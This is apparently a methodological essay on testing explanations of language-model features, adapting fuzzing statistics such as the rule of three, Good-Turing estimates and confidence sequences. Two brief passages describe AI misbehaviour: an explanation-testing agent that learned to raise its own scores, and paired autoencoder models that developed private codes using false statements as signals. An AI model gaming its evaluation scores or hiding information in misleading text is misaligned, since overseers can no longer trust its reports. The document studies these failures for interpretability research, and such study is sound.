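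Features are not entirely stable across training runs, even without random weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries trained from different random starts and found that only 44% to 68% of features had a close match in the other dictionary. An explanation can therefore identify a feature that another training run would not produce.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

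"Texts that contain a number" distinguished the months feature from its neighbour but described the months feature badly. Explanations from natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, may routinely do the same. These autoencoders explain a model's whole internal state at one token instead of a single feature. One language model turns the state into a paragraph, a second turns the paragraph back into a state, and the paragraph scores well if the rebuilt state is close to the original.

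Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score rewards only identification. They imagine an explanation that names some words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second model may need only those words to rebuild the state. Replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would then not lower the score unless it changed the rebuilt state. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description can identify a suspect without establishing what he did.

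The Anthropic researchers found, however, that deleting true claims about the input harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score does depend somewhat on truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rises with closeness to the right subject and true claims are usually the closest.

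Experiments mostly support them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a separate model only the explanation and asked it questions about the original text. They compared the right explanation with one from a closely related text that has a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". Early in training, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong one did, and within a few hundred training steps this rose to between three and eleven times. The explanations were getting better at identifying their own text. Over training, the share of claims that the text did not support also rose. In the four systems that Anthropic released, that share was between 76% and 93%, yet a reader with only the explanation could pick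 the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. (A claim without support in the text may still be true of the model's internal state, so these are not exactly rates of falsehood.)

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in explanations with false ones, one at a time, and checked whether the state rebuilt from the explanation got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which is a lower bound because the check is not very sensitive. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew every fact, the two models also developed private codes, in which the second model had learned to use false statements as signals. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained second model, the reconstruction mostly stopped depending on those statements.

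Explanations of single features have some protection against this. In detection, the judge gives the explanation its ordinary meaning and was not trained with the model that wrote it, so a private code would not help. But an explanation can still pass with a free-riding clause. "Names of months, which the model uses to plan a calendar" fits the same texts as "names of months". Deleting the clause gives an equivalent mutant, so no test based on activating and silent texts can support or refute the clause. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation in separate fields, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until someone has altered the state and checked the model's behaviour.

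## Estimating the failures that random testing has not found

A free-riding clause has no counterexamples for tests to find, but most wrong explanations have some, even if no test has included one yet. If the researcher draws the texts at random, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how common the undiscovered counterexamples are.

### No counterexample in 2,000 tests

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ texts independently from one population, and the explanation agrees with the feature on all of them. Let $p$ be the failure rate, the share of texts in the population on which the two disagree. A clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies

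$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 2,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, provided they have more than 30 patients.

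The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated runs. If the true failure rate were above 0.15%, fewer than 5% of such runs would find no failures. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below 0.15% is almost exactly 95%. The residual risk, the probability that the next text drawn in the same way reveals a failure, is then $1/(n+2)$, or 0.05%.

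*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing evidence about medical treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In tests of explanations, thoroughness depends on how reliably the judge recognises counterexamples. If the judge recognises only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 2,000 tests with no failures found rises from 0.15% to 0.19%.

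The limit applies only to texts drawn in the same way, so testing on 2,000 English news articles gives no guarantee about French hospital letters. Even within one population, an explanation of a rare feature can have a low failure rate and still miss a large share of the activating texts. In the invented set of 100,000 texts, "month names in dates" fails only on the 100 texts (0.1%) whose dates have a weekday and no month. It passes 2,000 random tests 14% of the time. When it does, the limit of 0.15% is correct, but the explanation misses a quarter of the activating texts.

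The remedy is to sample separately from texts that activate the feature and texts that fit the explanation. If 300 random activating texts all fit the explanation, it misses at most 1% of activating texts, with 95% confidence. Testing another 300 random texts that fit the explanation can bound the share that don't activate the feature in the same way.

### Kinds of counterexample as species

The rule of three no longer applies once a counterexample turns up. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) offers an alternative from ecology. An ecologist who catches many insect species only once can infer that the forest probably holds many more uncaught species. Böhme treats each test input as an individual and some property of the program's behaviour, such as the path it takes through the code, as its species. This method can be adapted to explanations by treating each kind of counterexample as a species.

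Let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that appeared in exactly one of $n$ tests. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows a new kind, is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, imagine shuffling the tests. The last one shows a new kind of failure only if no other test shows the same kind. This is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ tests, so the chance that the last test shows a new kind is $f_1/n$. The chance for the next test is about the same or slightly lower.

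Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, simulates a simplified version of their problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2% used a key that had not occurred in the first 2,000.

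A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If kind $i$ appears $\lambda_i$ times on average, and $n$ is large, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are roughly

$$\mathbb{E}f_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}f_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}f_2 = \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $(\mathbb{E}f_1)^2 \leq 2\,\mathbb{E}f_0\,\mathbb{E}f_2$. Replacing the expectations with the observed counts, and adding a small correction for the number of tests, gives

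$$\hat f_0 = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The result comes from an inequality, so it is a lower bound rather than a best guess. It is close to the true number only if the rare kinds of failure are about equally common.

Suppose 500 random tests of an explanation reveal 20 counterexamples of nine kinds. Four kinds appear once, two appear twice, and three appear four times each. Then

$$\hat U = \frac{4}{500} = 0.8\%, \qquad \hat f_0 = \frac{499}{500}\cdot\frac{4^2}{2\cdot 2} \approx 4.$$

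The next test has about a 0.8% chance of revealing a new kind of counterexample, and about four kinds remain unseen. Its chance of revealing a counterexample of any kind is still about 4% (20/500). If the researcher rewrites the explanation to fix all nine known kinds without introducing new errors, the failure rate should fall to about 0.8%.

Both estimates are rough. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is below $1/n$, and concludes that the estimate is accurate for large $n$. At 500 tests, this bound guarantees only a typical error below 4.5 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an estimate of 0.8%. A standard approximation for these counts puts the typical error at about 0.6 points. The estimate of unseen kinds is even less stable. It would fall from 4 to 1.5 if one of the four kinds seen once had appeared a second time, and rise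 to about 12 if one of the two kinds seen twice had appeared only once.

Fuzzing campaigns have much more data, but their estimates can also be wrong. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been reached once and 70 twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of about 6,370 paths in total from these counts. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was apparently almost 1,000 too high. This may be because AFL adapts its search to what it finds, which breaks the assumption that tests are independent.

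### From new kinds to residual risk

Böhme also uses the discovery probability when no test has failed, in which case the kinds must describe the passing tests. For explanations, each kind could be a combination of a text's language and how it uses a month's name.

Each kind can be divided into a group of texts that the explanation gets right and a group of texts it gets wrong. If no test has failed, every group of texts it gets wrong is unseen. The next test can fail only by landing in one of these groups, so the probability of a failure is at most the probability of landing in an unseen group. The division leaves $f_1$ unchanged, because the explanation got every tested text right, so $f_1/n$ also estimates the probability of landing in an unseen group.

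The inequality holds for the true discovery probability, but the estimate can be too low. Suppose that 500 clean tests cover ten kinds of text, each dozens of times. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. But counterexamples within one of those kinds could still make up 0.1% of all texts, and 500 tests would miss them 61% of the time. The rule of three allows for such counterexamples, since its upper limit on the failure rate after 500 clean tests is 0.6%.

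The estimate can also be needlessly high. If 40 kinds of text appear once in 500 tests without failures, the estimate is 8%, while the rule of three still gives 0.6%. The rule of three is therefore the better limit on residual risk when the tests are independent and none fail. The 8% is useful as an estimate of how much of the population belongs to kinds of text missing from the suite, and calculating it doesn't require a complete list of cases.

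### Several kinds in one test

A single test often shows several new things at once, and the Good-Turing estimate then counts each of them separately. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), correct this. They distinguish three quantities:

$$\text{residual risk} \;\leq\; \text{discovery probability} \;\leq\; \text{expected number of new kinds in the next test}.$$

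The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of code blocks that have run in exactly one test by the number of tests. It approximates the expected number of new blocks in the next test, which can be far above the discovery probability. In one example, the first test of an imaginary program runs 23 blocks, so the estimate is 23, which is impossible for a probability. The hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch, which raises the number of blocks seen once from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21.

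Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one block seen only once. Among the first hundred tests, there are three of these, so their estimate is 0.03. The two methods agree if every test shows only one kind.

The same correction could matter for explanations. A lenient judge might count "June may march at dawn" as a counterexample of three kinds, since it uses one month's name for a person and two others as verbs. If three of the four kinds seen only once in the 500 tests came from this text, the four kinds would come from only two tests, and the estimate would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%.

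On eight real programs, the corrected estimate had a median error about one-fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate. In tests of the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes on average. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good-Turing estimate after almost 6 hours, so using the corrected estimate can save a lot of time.

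The corrected estimate is still a poor measure of the risk of bugs, because most new code that a test reaches has no bugs. On four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the measured risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the Good-Turing estimate.

### What counts as one kind

All these estimates depend on how the tester groups the results. Software testers have to group crashes, since one bug can crash a program thousands of times during a fuzzing campaign. Crash deduplication tools usually group crashes by where the program stopped or by the sequence of function calls that led there. These groups match the bugs only roughly, because one bug can cause crashes in several places and two bugs can cause crashes in the same place.

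Counterexamples to an explanation have no crash location, so the researcher must decide how to group them. The table shows how regrouping the same 20 counterexamples changes the estimates.

| Grouping | Kinds seen once | Kinds seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine kinds | 4 | 2 | 0.8% | 4 |
| Two kinds seen once become one | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.7 |
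| One kind seen twice becomes two | 6 | 1 | 1.2% | 18 |
| Every counterexample is its own kind | 20 | 0 | 4.0% | 190 |

(The last row uses Chao's alternative formula for when no kind appears twice, which replaces $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ with $f_1(f_1-1)/2$.)

Small decisions about how to group failures can change the estimate of unseen kinds. A researcher might treat "June Carter" and "Theresa May" as one kind, personal names, or as two, first names and surnames. Splitting them could by itself raise the estimate from 4 to 18.

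One reasonable rule is to group counterexamples that the same change to the explanation would fix, as programmers attribute two crashes to one bug if a single repair stops both. Adding "in dates" to "names of months" would fix both "June Carter" and "June is the wettest month", so they would be one kind. But changing the explanation to "names of months, but not of people" would fix only "June Carter". The researcher should therefore choose the grouping before counting. When the choice is unclear, the finer grouping is more cautious, because splitting a kind can never lower the Good-Turing estimate.

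### Choosing among many candidate explanations

The rule of three applies when the researcher chose the explanation before the tests. If she keeps one of fifty candidates because it passed every test, the limit on its failure rate has to account for all fifty. The probability that at least one candidate with a failure rate of $p$ or more passes all $n$ tests is at most $50(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a limit of about $6.9/n$ for large $n$.

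After 2,000 tests, the failure rate could be as high as 0.15% for one explanation chosen in advance and 0.34% for the best of fifty. After ten tests, those limits are 26% and 50%.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general guarantee that also covers imperfect explanations. It limits the gap between an explanation's score on the test data and its true score in the population. Let $C$ be the set of candidates. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the feature agree, the gap is at most

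$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every candidate at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It follows that the true score of the candidate with the best test score is within twice this amount of the best true score in the set.

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. With $n = 2{,}000$ tests and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 3.0 percentage points for one candidate, 5.1 for a thousand and 6.6 for a million. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Yan and colleagues found that the error shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem predicts.

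But even a 3-point limit is too loose for accuracy on a rare feature. An explanation that fits no text is correct on about 99.6% of the texts in the invented set, because the months feature does not activate on them. Recall (which Yan and colleagues call precision, because they treat the explanation as the truth) would be a better measure, but then $n$ counts only activating texts. A random sample of 2,000 texts contains about eight that activate the months feature, so the limit on the gap in recall is 48 points even for a single candidate. With 2,000 activating texts, the limit would be 3 points.

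The theorem assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the population, and that the set of candidates is finite and does not depend on the test data. Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on vision models, where methods often choose a label from a fixed list. A language model that can write any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{100}$ possible explanations. If the model is given the test texts before it writes, all of these count as candidates, and the limit for accuracy after 2,000 tests is 24 points. Testing the finished explanation on 2,000 fresh texts lowers the limit to 3 points, because there is only one candidate.

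The guarantee also depends on knowing which inputs fit each explanation. If the judge misreads an explanation, the guarantee applies to the judge's reading.

### Thousands of features at once

The more features a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one bad explanation passes, even if each feature has only one candidate. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 explanations on 300 texts each and accepts those with no failures. An explanation with a failure rate of 1% passes with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. The table shows the expected results if some explanations have this failure rate and the others are exactly right.

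| Explanations with a 1% failure rate | Of these, pass by luck | Exact explanations, all of which pass | Share of passes due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 196 | 6,000 | 3% |
| 9,000 | 441 | 1,000 | 31% |

The test is equally strict in both rows, but the share of lucky passes is much higher in the second row because most of the explanations there were wrong.

The safest remedy is to require a 95% chance that no bad explanation passes at all. This takes 1,215 tests per feature, about four times as many. A less demanding goal is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted explanations that are wrong. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, first calculates for each explanation how probable such a good result would be if its failure rate were 1%. It then sorts these $m$ probabilities from lowest to highest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the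 largest number that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{kq}{m}$$

and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will tolerate. With 9,000 bad explanations and $q = 0.1$, 460 tests per feature are enough. About 1,088 explanations would pass, 88 of them by luck. The procedure's guarantee can fail if the results for different features depend on each other in certain ways, which is possible when the researcher tests them all on the same texts.

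Interpretability researchers have begun to use such corrections, though for different claims. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looks for features that help predict whether a film review is positive. The method takes the 512 most active of 32,768 features and creates a fake copy of each. The copies imitate the correlations between the features but add no information about the reviews. A classifier receives both sets, and the method uses the fakes that appear more useful than their originals to estimate how often an apparent link is due to chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selects 129 features.

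A feature can fail a strict filter and still carry information, so failing it doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so the share of errors among these 129 features could be higher. The 10% also depends on how well the fakes, which Enkhbayar draws from a normal distribution, imitate features that are often exactly zero. Most importantly, the method tests whether a feature is related to sentiment, so a selected feature could still have a false explanation.

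Correcting for luck also does not show what a feature does inside the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use such a correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, to select features related to a model's answers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they prove that a feature's correlation with the answers does not in general determine the effect of changing that feature.

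## Statistics for a search that adapts to what it finds

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate assume that the researcher draws every text at random from one population, but an adversarial tester chooses texts based on what it has already found. Once an agent notices that the months feature does not activate on "June is the wettest month", it will try "July is too hot for tennis" and similar sentences. If half of its next 100 texts are counterexamples to "names of months", that rate shows how good the agent is at finding counterexamples, while the explanation is still wrong about only 0.3% of the invented set of 100,000 texts.

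### Adaptive bias in fuzzing

Software testers encountered this problem with greybox fuzzers, the most popular kind. A fuzzer generates test inputs by randomly altering a few example inputs, called seeds. A blackbox fuzzer uses the same seeds throughout, while a greybox fuzzer adds to its seeds every input that reaches new code. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, explains that each addition changes the distribution of later inputs, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises as the fuzzer runs.

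The resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that remains in a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. (The Good-Turing estimates that Lee and Böhme found too high came from fuzzing with a fixed distribution.)

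A tester of explanations could make the same mistake. For example, a tester might alter texts from a pool of full dates and produce a month outside a date only once in 1,000 attempts. After 300 tests without a failure, the rule of three would give a risk below 1%. But the 300th text, a sentence about the weather on 14 June, was new, so the tester added it to the pool. Altering that sentence produces a counterexample such as "June is the wettest month" one time in 20. If the tester now starts from that sentence half the time, the next text has about a 2.5% chance of being a counterexample.

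The bias can also go the other way. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built could see its scores and learned to raise them. A tester with that incentive may end up choosing texts where the explanation's predictions are correct, so its results would understate the failure rate in ordinary text.

It is unclear how long a tester must wait for the bias to fade. Böhme argued in 2018 that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, because a greybox fuzzer that finds nothing new stops changing its seeds. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues point out in their 2026 plan for experiments, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, that the bias might instead level off or grow again.

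Slow progress is also easy to mistake for the end of a search. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues examined week-long campaigns on 32 programs and could identify a maximum level of coverage for only one. For most of the others, coverage rose linearly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in time covered about the same amount of new code. Plotted on an ordinary time axis, that curve appears to flatten.

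### Stopping when the results look good

Even random tests can mislead if the researcher decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose she wants to show that an explanation fails on fewer than 10% of the texts that fit it. The usual 95% test accepts the explanation after 29 texts with no failures, 46 with at most one, or 61 with at most two. Each rule is sound if she chooses it in advance, because an explanation that fails on exactly 10% of texts would pass less than 5% of the time. But if she starts with 29 texts and extends the test to 46 and then 61 if the explanation hasn't passed, that same explanation passes 9% of the time. Further extensions raise that chance.

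A tester can safely stop at the first counterexample under the strict pass rule, but stopping to accept an explanation or report a rate causes problems.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a way to stop testing at any time and still report a valid limit. Asiaee designed the method for claims about circuits, small sets of a model's parts that supposedly produce a behaviour. Researchers test these claims by intervening on the model, for instance by copying the activations of some parts from one run into another. Each intervention gets a score between 0 and 1. Using the method on texts and explanations is an adaptation.

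The first step is to declare the population of inputs, the population of interventions, and the score $Y$. The quantity to estimate is the mean score $\theta = \mathbb{E}[Y]$ over those populations. The choice of populations can change $\theta$ a lot. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each intervention swapped about a tenth of the remaining units, but only 69% when it swapped about half. For an explanation, $Y$ can be 1 if the judge and the feature disagree about a text and 0 if they agree, which makes $\theta$ the failure rate over the declared populations.

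The second step replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$\Pr[\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Since all the intervals are right at once with this probability, the one at which the researcher happens to stop is right too. The simplest construction divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. Test $n$ receives the share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The interval then extends on either side of the observed mean by

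$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 tests, $b_n$ is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 when the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance.

### Weights that undo the aim of the search

A researcher may also want to sample more heavily where failures seem likely. Asiaee allows this if some of the draws still come from the declared population. Let $\Pi$ be the target distribution and $\tilde q_t$ the distribution that the search prefers at step $t$, given everything it has seen so far. The next test comes from the mixture

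$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of adaptive sampling. Each score then gets the weight $w_t = \Pi/q_t$, evaluated at the test drawn, and the estimate is the average of $w_tY_t$. This is importance weighting. A test that the search makes ten times as likely counts one tenth as much, so the expected value of the average is still $\theta$:

$$\sum_x q_t(x)\,\frac{\Pi(x)}{q_t(x)}\,Y(x) = \sum_x \Pi(x)\,Y(x) = \theta.$$

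Ecologists use the same kind of correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when they concentrate their sampling where they have already found a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommended developing similar corrections for fuzzing.

In the invented set, 0.2% of the texts mention a month outside a date. Suppose the search always picks these texts and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mixture then draws them with probability $0.5 \times 0.002 + 0.5 = 0.501$, so each has a weight of $0.002/0.501$, or about 0.004. Every other text has a weight of 2. Of 1,000 tests, about 501 use texts with a month outside a date, and the explanation "names of months" fails on all of them. This makes the raw failure rate about 50%, but these failures add only 0.2 percentage points to the weighted estimate. Failures on dates with only a weekday add another 0.1 points on average, which gives the correct total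 of 0.3%.

Half of the draws now go to months outside dates, so 1,000 tests contain, on average, half as many weekday dates as before, and each one counts double in the estimate. An error that the search doesn't target, such as one on weekday dates, therefore becomes harder to find and makes the estimate noisier.

The mixture at least puts a limit on the weights. Since $q_t$ is never less than $(1-\alpha)\Pi$, no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$. The simple confidence sequence widens by that factor, which is 2 when $\alpha$ is one half. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so the researcher needs about four times as many. To get within five percentage points takes 4,172 tests without adaptive sampling and about 19,100 with it. (The ratio is somewhat above four because $\delta_n$ keeps shrinking.)

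### Betting against a failure rate

These numbers are large because the simple bound ignores how much the scores vary. Asiaee's better version treats each possible value $m$ of the mean as a claim to bet against. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, after $n$ tests, has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^n \big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before test $t$. If $m$ is the true mean, every bet is fair. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence sequence discards any $m$ against which the gambler's capital reaches 20.

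To test the claim that an explanation fails on 10% of texts, a researcher could make a constant bet of $\lambda = -0.5$. Each success multiplies her capital by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. The bet is fair if the claim is true, because $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$. If no test fails, her capital passes 20 at the 62nd text, and she can reject the claim. The exact version of the rule of three needs only 29 texts, but she must fix that number in advance and see no failures, whereas with betting she can continue after a few failures.

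Asiaee's method adjusts its bets as results come in. When the reduced network was a copy of the original, the method took 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, compared with 889 for the simple bound. For a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, it took 102 tests to establish that the circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour under study, compared with 1,875. Asiaee reports that the method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in these experiments.

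Even with betting-based statistics, adaptive sampling can need more tests than random sampling. Asiaee compared random interventions with a search that learned from its failures, using five runs of each. Showing that one reduced network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took a median of 1,217 random tests and 3,800 adaptive ones. Showing that another agreed less than 70% of the time took 88 random tests and 118 adaptive ones. The second result may not generalize, because that network disagreed with the original on almost half of the tests, and random sampling finds such common failures quickly. Counterexamples to an explanation can be hundreds of times rarer. It still seems sensible to use adaptive search to find counterexamples and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

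### Known probabilities for texts

Using one campaign both to find counterexamples and to estimate the failure rate requires knowing each text's probability in the declared population and its probability under the search. When a language model writes the texts freely, the researcher may be able to compute how likely it was to write "July is too hot for tennis", but she has no good estimate of how often that exact sentence occurs in ordinary text. If the declared population is a corpus that lacks the sentence, its weight is zero. The sentence still refutes the explanation "names of months" under the strict rule, but it adds nothing to the estimated failure rate.

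Sampling by listed case avoids this difficulty. A program sorts the whole corpus into cases, such as full dates, months outside dates, dates with only a weekday, and everything else. An agent can use the results so far to rank the cases. The program turns the ranking into probabilities, picks a case, and draws one of its texts at random. The researcher then knows exactly how likely each case was to be picked and how likely each text was to be drawn from it. The program may sort some texts wrongly without biasing the estimate, because the weights depend only on how many texts each case contains. But the agent must rank the cases before it sees the next result, and the "everything else" case must always have some chance of being picked.

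As with random tests, a rare feature requires separate campaigns for texts that fit the explanation and for texts that activate the feature.

### Planted errors as a test of the searcher

When an agent writes its own texts, a researcher can still measure how often it catches false explanations. She gives it a mix of explanations she knows to be true and explanations she knows to be false, then counts how many of each it refutes. For example, if she builds a simple detector that fires only on months inside dates, "names of months in dates" is a true explanation of it and "names of months" is a false one.

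Let $\pi$ be the probability that an explanation is false before the search, $s$ the share of false explanations that the searcher refutes, and $f$ the share of true ones that it wrongly refutes. If the searcher finds nothing,

$$\Pr[\text{false} \mid \text{no refutation}] = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the search refutes 45 of 50 planted false explanations and never refutes a true one. This 90% success rate is an estimate of the search's severity. If an explanation has a 50% prior probability of being false, the search's failure to refute it lowers that probability to $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%.

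The share of surviving explanations that are false depends as much on the prior as on the searcher. If nine in ten explanations in a dictionary are false, 47% of those that survive the same search are false too. The search's success rate is also uncertain because it was estimated from fifty planted errors, and its 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. With an even prior, the 9% estimate of the false share could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

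These figures assume that the searcher finds real errors as easily as planted ones, which is doubtful. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that checks answers a language model has drawn from a database. Its judge-based checks held back 70% to 90% of the planted errors, though the system would have held back some of those answers anyway. The system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. If a searcher that refuted 90% of planted errors refuted only 43.7% of real ones, the 9% would become 36%.

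Planted errors are often too obvious. Five leading models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations, but most of those errors were large. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a small study of one model checking documents, the model caught the most plausible alterations least often. A researcher should therefore plant near misses, such as "month names in dates" for the months feature, rather than "names of rivers". Errors people have found in real automatic explanations would be better still.

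The number of planted errors matters more than the number of runs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for one planted flaw in each of 24 medical models. It searched each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the paper counts 24 results instead of 72 and gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. The one flaw the language model missed was the smallest of its type.

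The rating also applies to the whole procedure, so changing the judge, the number of texts or the stopping rule changes it. The true explanations in the trial should include a few that are barely accurate enough for the researcher to accept, because a search that stops at three counterexamples of each kind may refute those too.

A searcher may also report a pattern in the failures, for example that an explanation fails mostly in recipes. If it compared dozens of patterns, one may stand out by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measures this risk for failures of language models by shuffling the errors among the examples, so that any pattern found afterwards is false. On one benchmark, its method reported a pattern in 9.8% of the shuffles, and in 3.7% when the pattern also had to hold on held-out examples. In simulated data with a real pattern, the method confirmed the pattern about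 80% of the time only when the error rates inside and outside it differed by at least 36 percentage points, so it would miss many patterns with smaller differences.

### Reporting a campaign

Fuzzing researchers learned to report their campaigns carefully after many unreliable comparisons. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. They also ran experiments with AFL and a faster variant, AFLFast, usually with at least 30 runs of 24 hours per setting.

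Comparing single runs could rank two fuzzers in the wrong order. On one program, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. The results also depended on the time limit and the seed files. In another comparison on the same program, AFLFast was significantly ahead after 6 hours, but AFL was significantly ahead after 24. AFLFast's large advantage with an empty seed file disappeared when both fuzzers started from a valid one.

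Later practice is mixed. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment and 63% used no statistical test. With three runs of each fuzzer, the most common test can never reach significance at the 5% level, because even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, a split that complete occurs by chance in 2 of the 20 possible orderings, or 10% of the time. *FirmReBugger* (2026) uses ten runs of 24 hours and reports how consistently each fuzzer finds the same bugs. Ten may be more than some comparisons need, since *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reached the same conclusions about its fuzzers with 5 runs as with 20.

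These standards adapt easily to explanations:

| Fuzzing | Searching for counterexamples to an explanation |
|---|---|
| Ten or more runs, with the spread of results | Several runs with different starting texts, including those that found nothing |
| At least 24 hours per run, with results plotted over time | A fixed number of texts and judge calls, with counterexamples plotted against texts tried |
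| The same seeds for every fuzzer | The same starting texts for every searcher |
| Bugs, not crashing inputs | Counterexamples grouped by the change that would fix them |
| An established fuzzer as a baseline | The same language model, writing as many texts without seeing any activations |

A researcher with a fixed budget can still stop early if they use a confidence sequence. Asiaee's checklist also includes the declared populations, the value of $\alpha$, and either a correction for choosing among many candidates or a statement that no correction was made.

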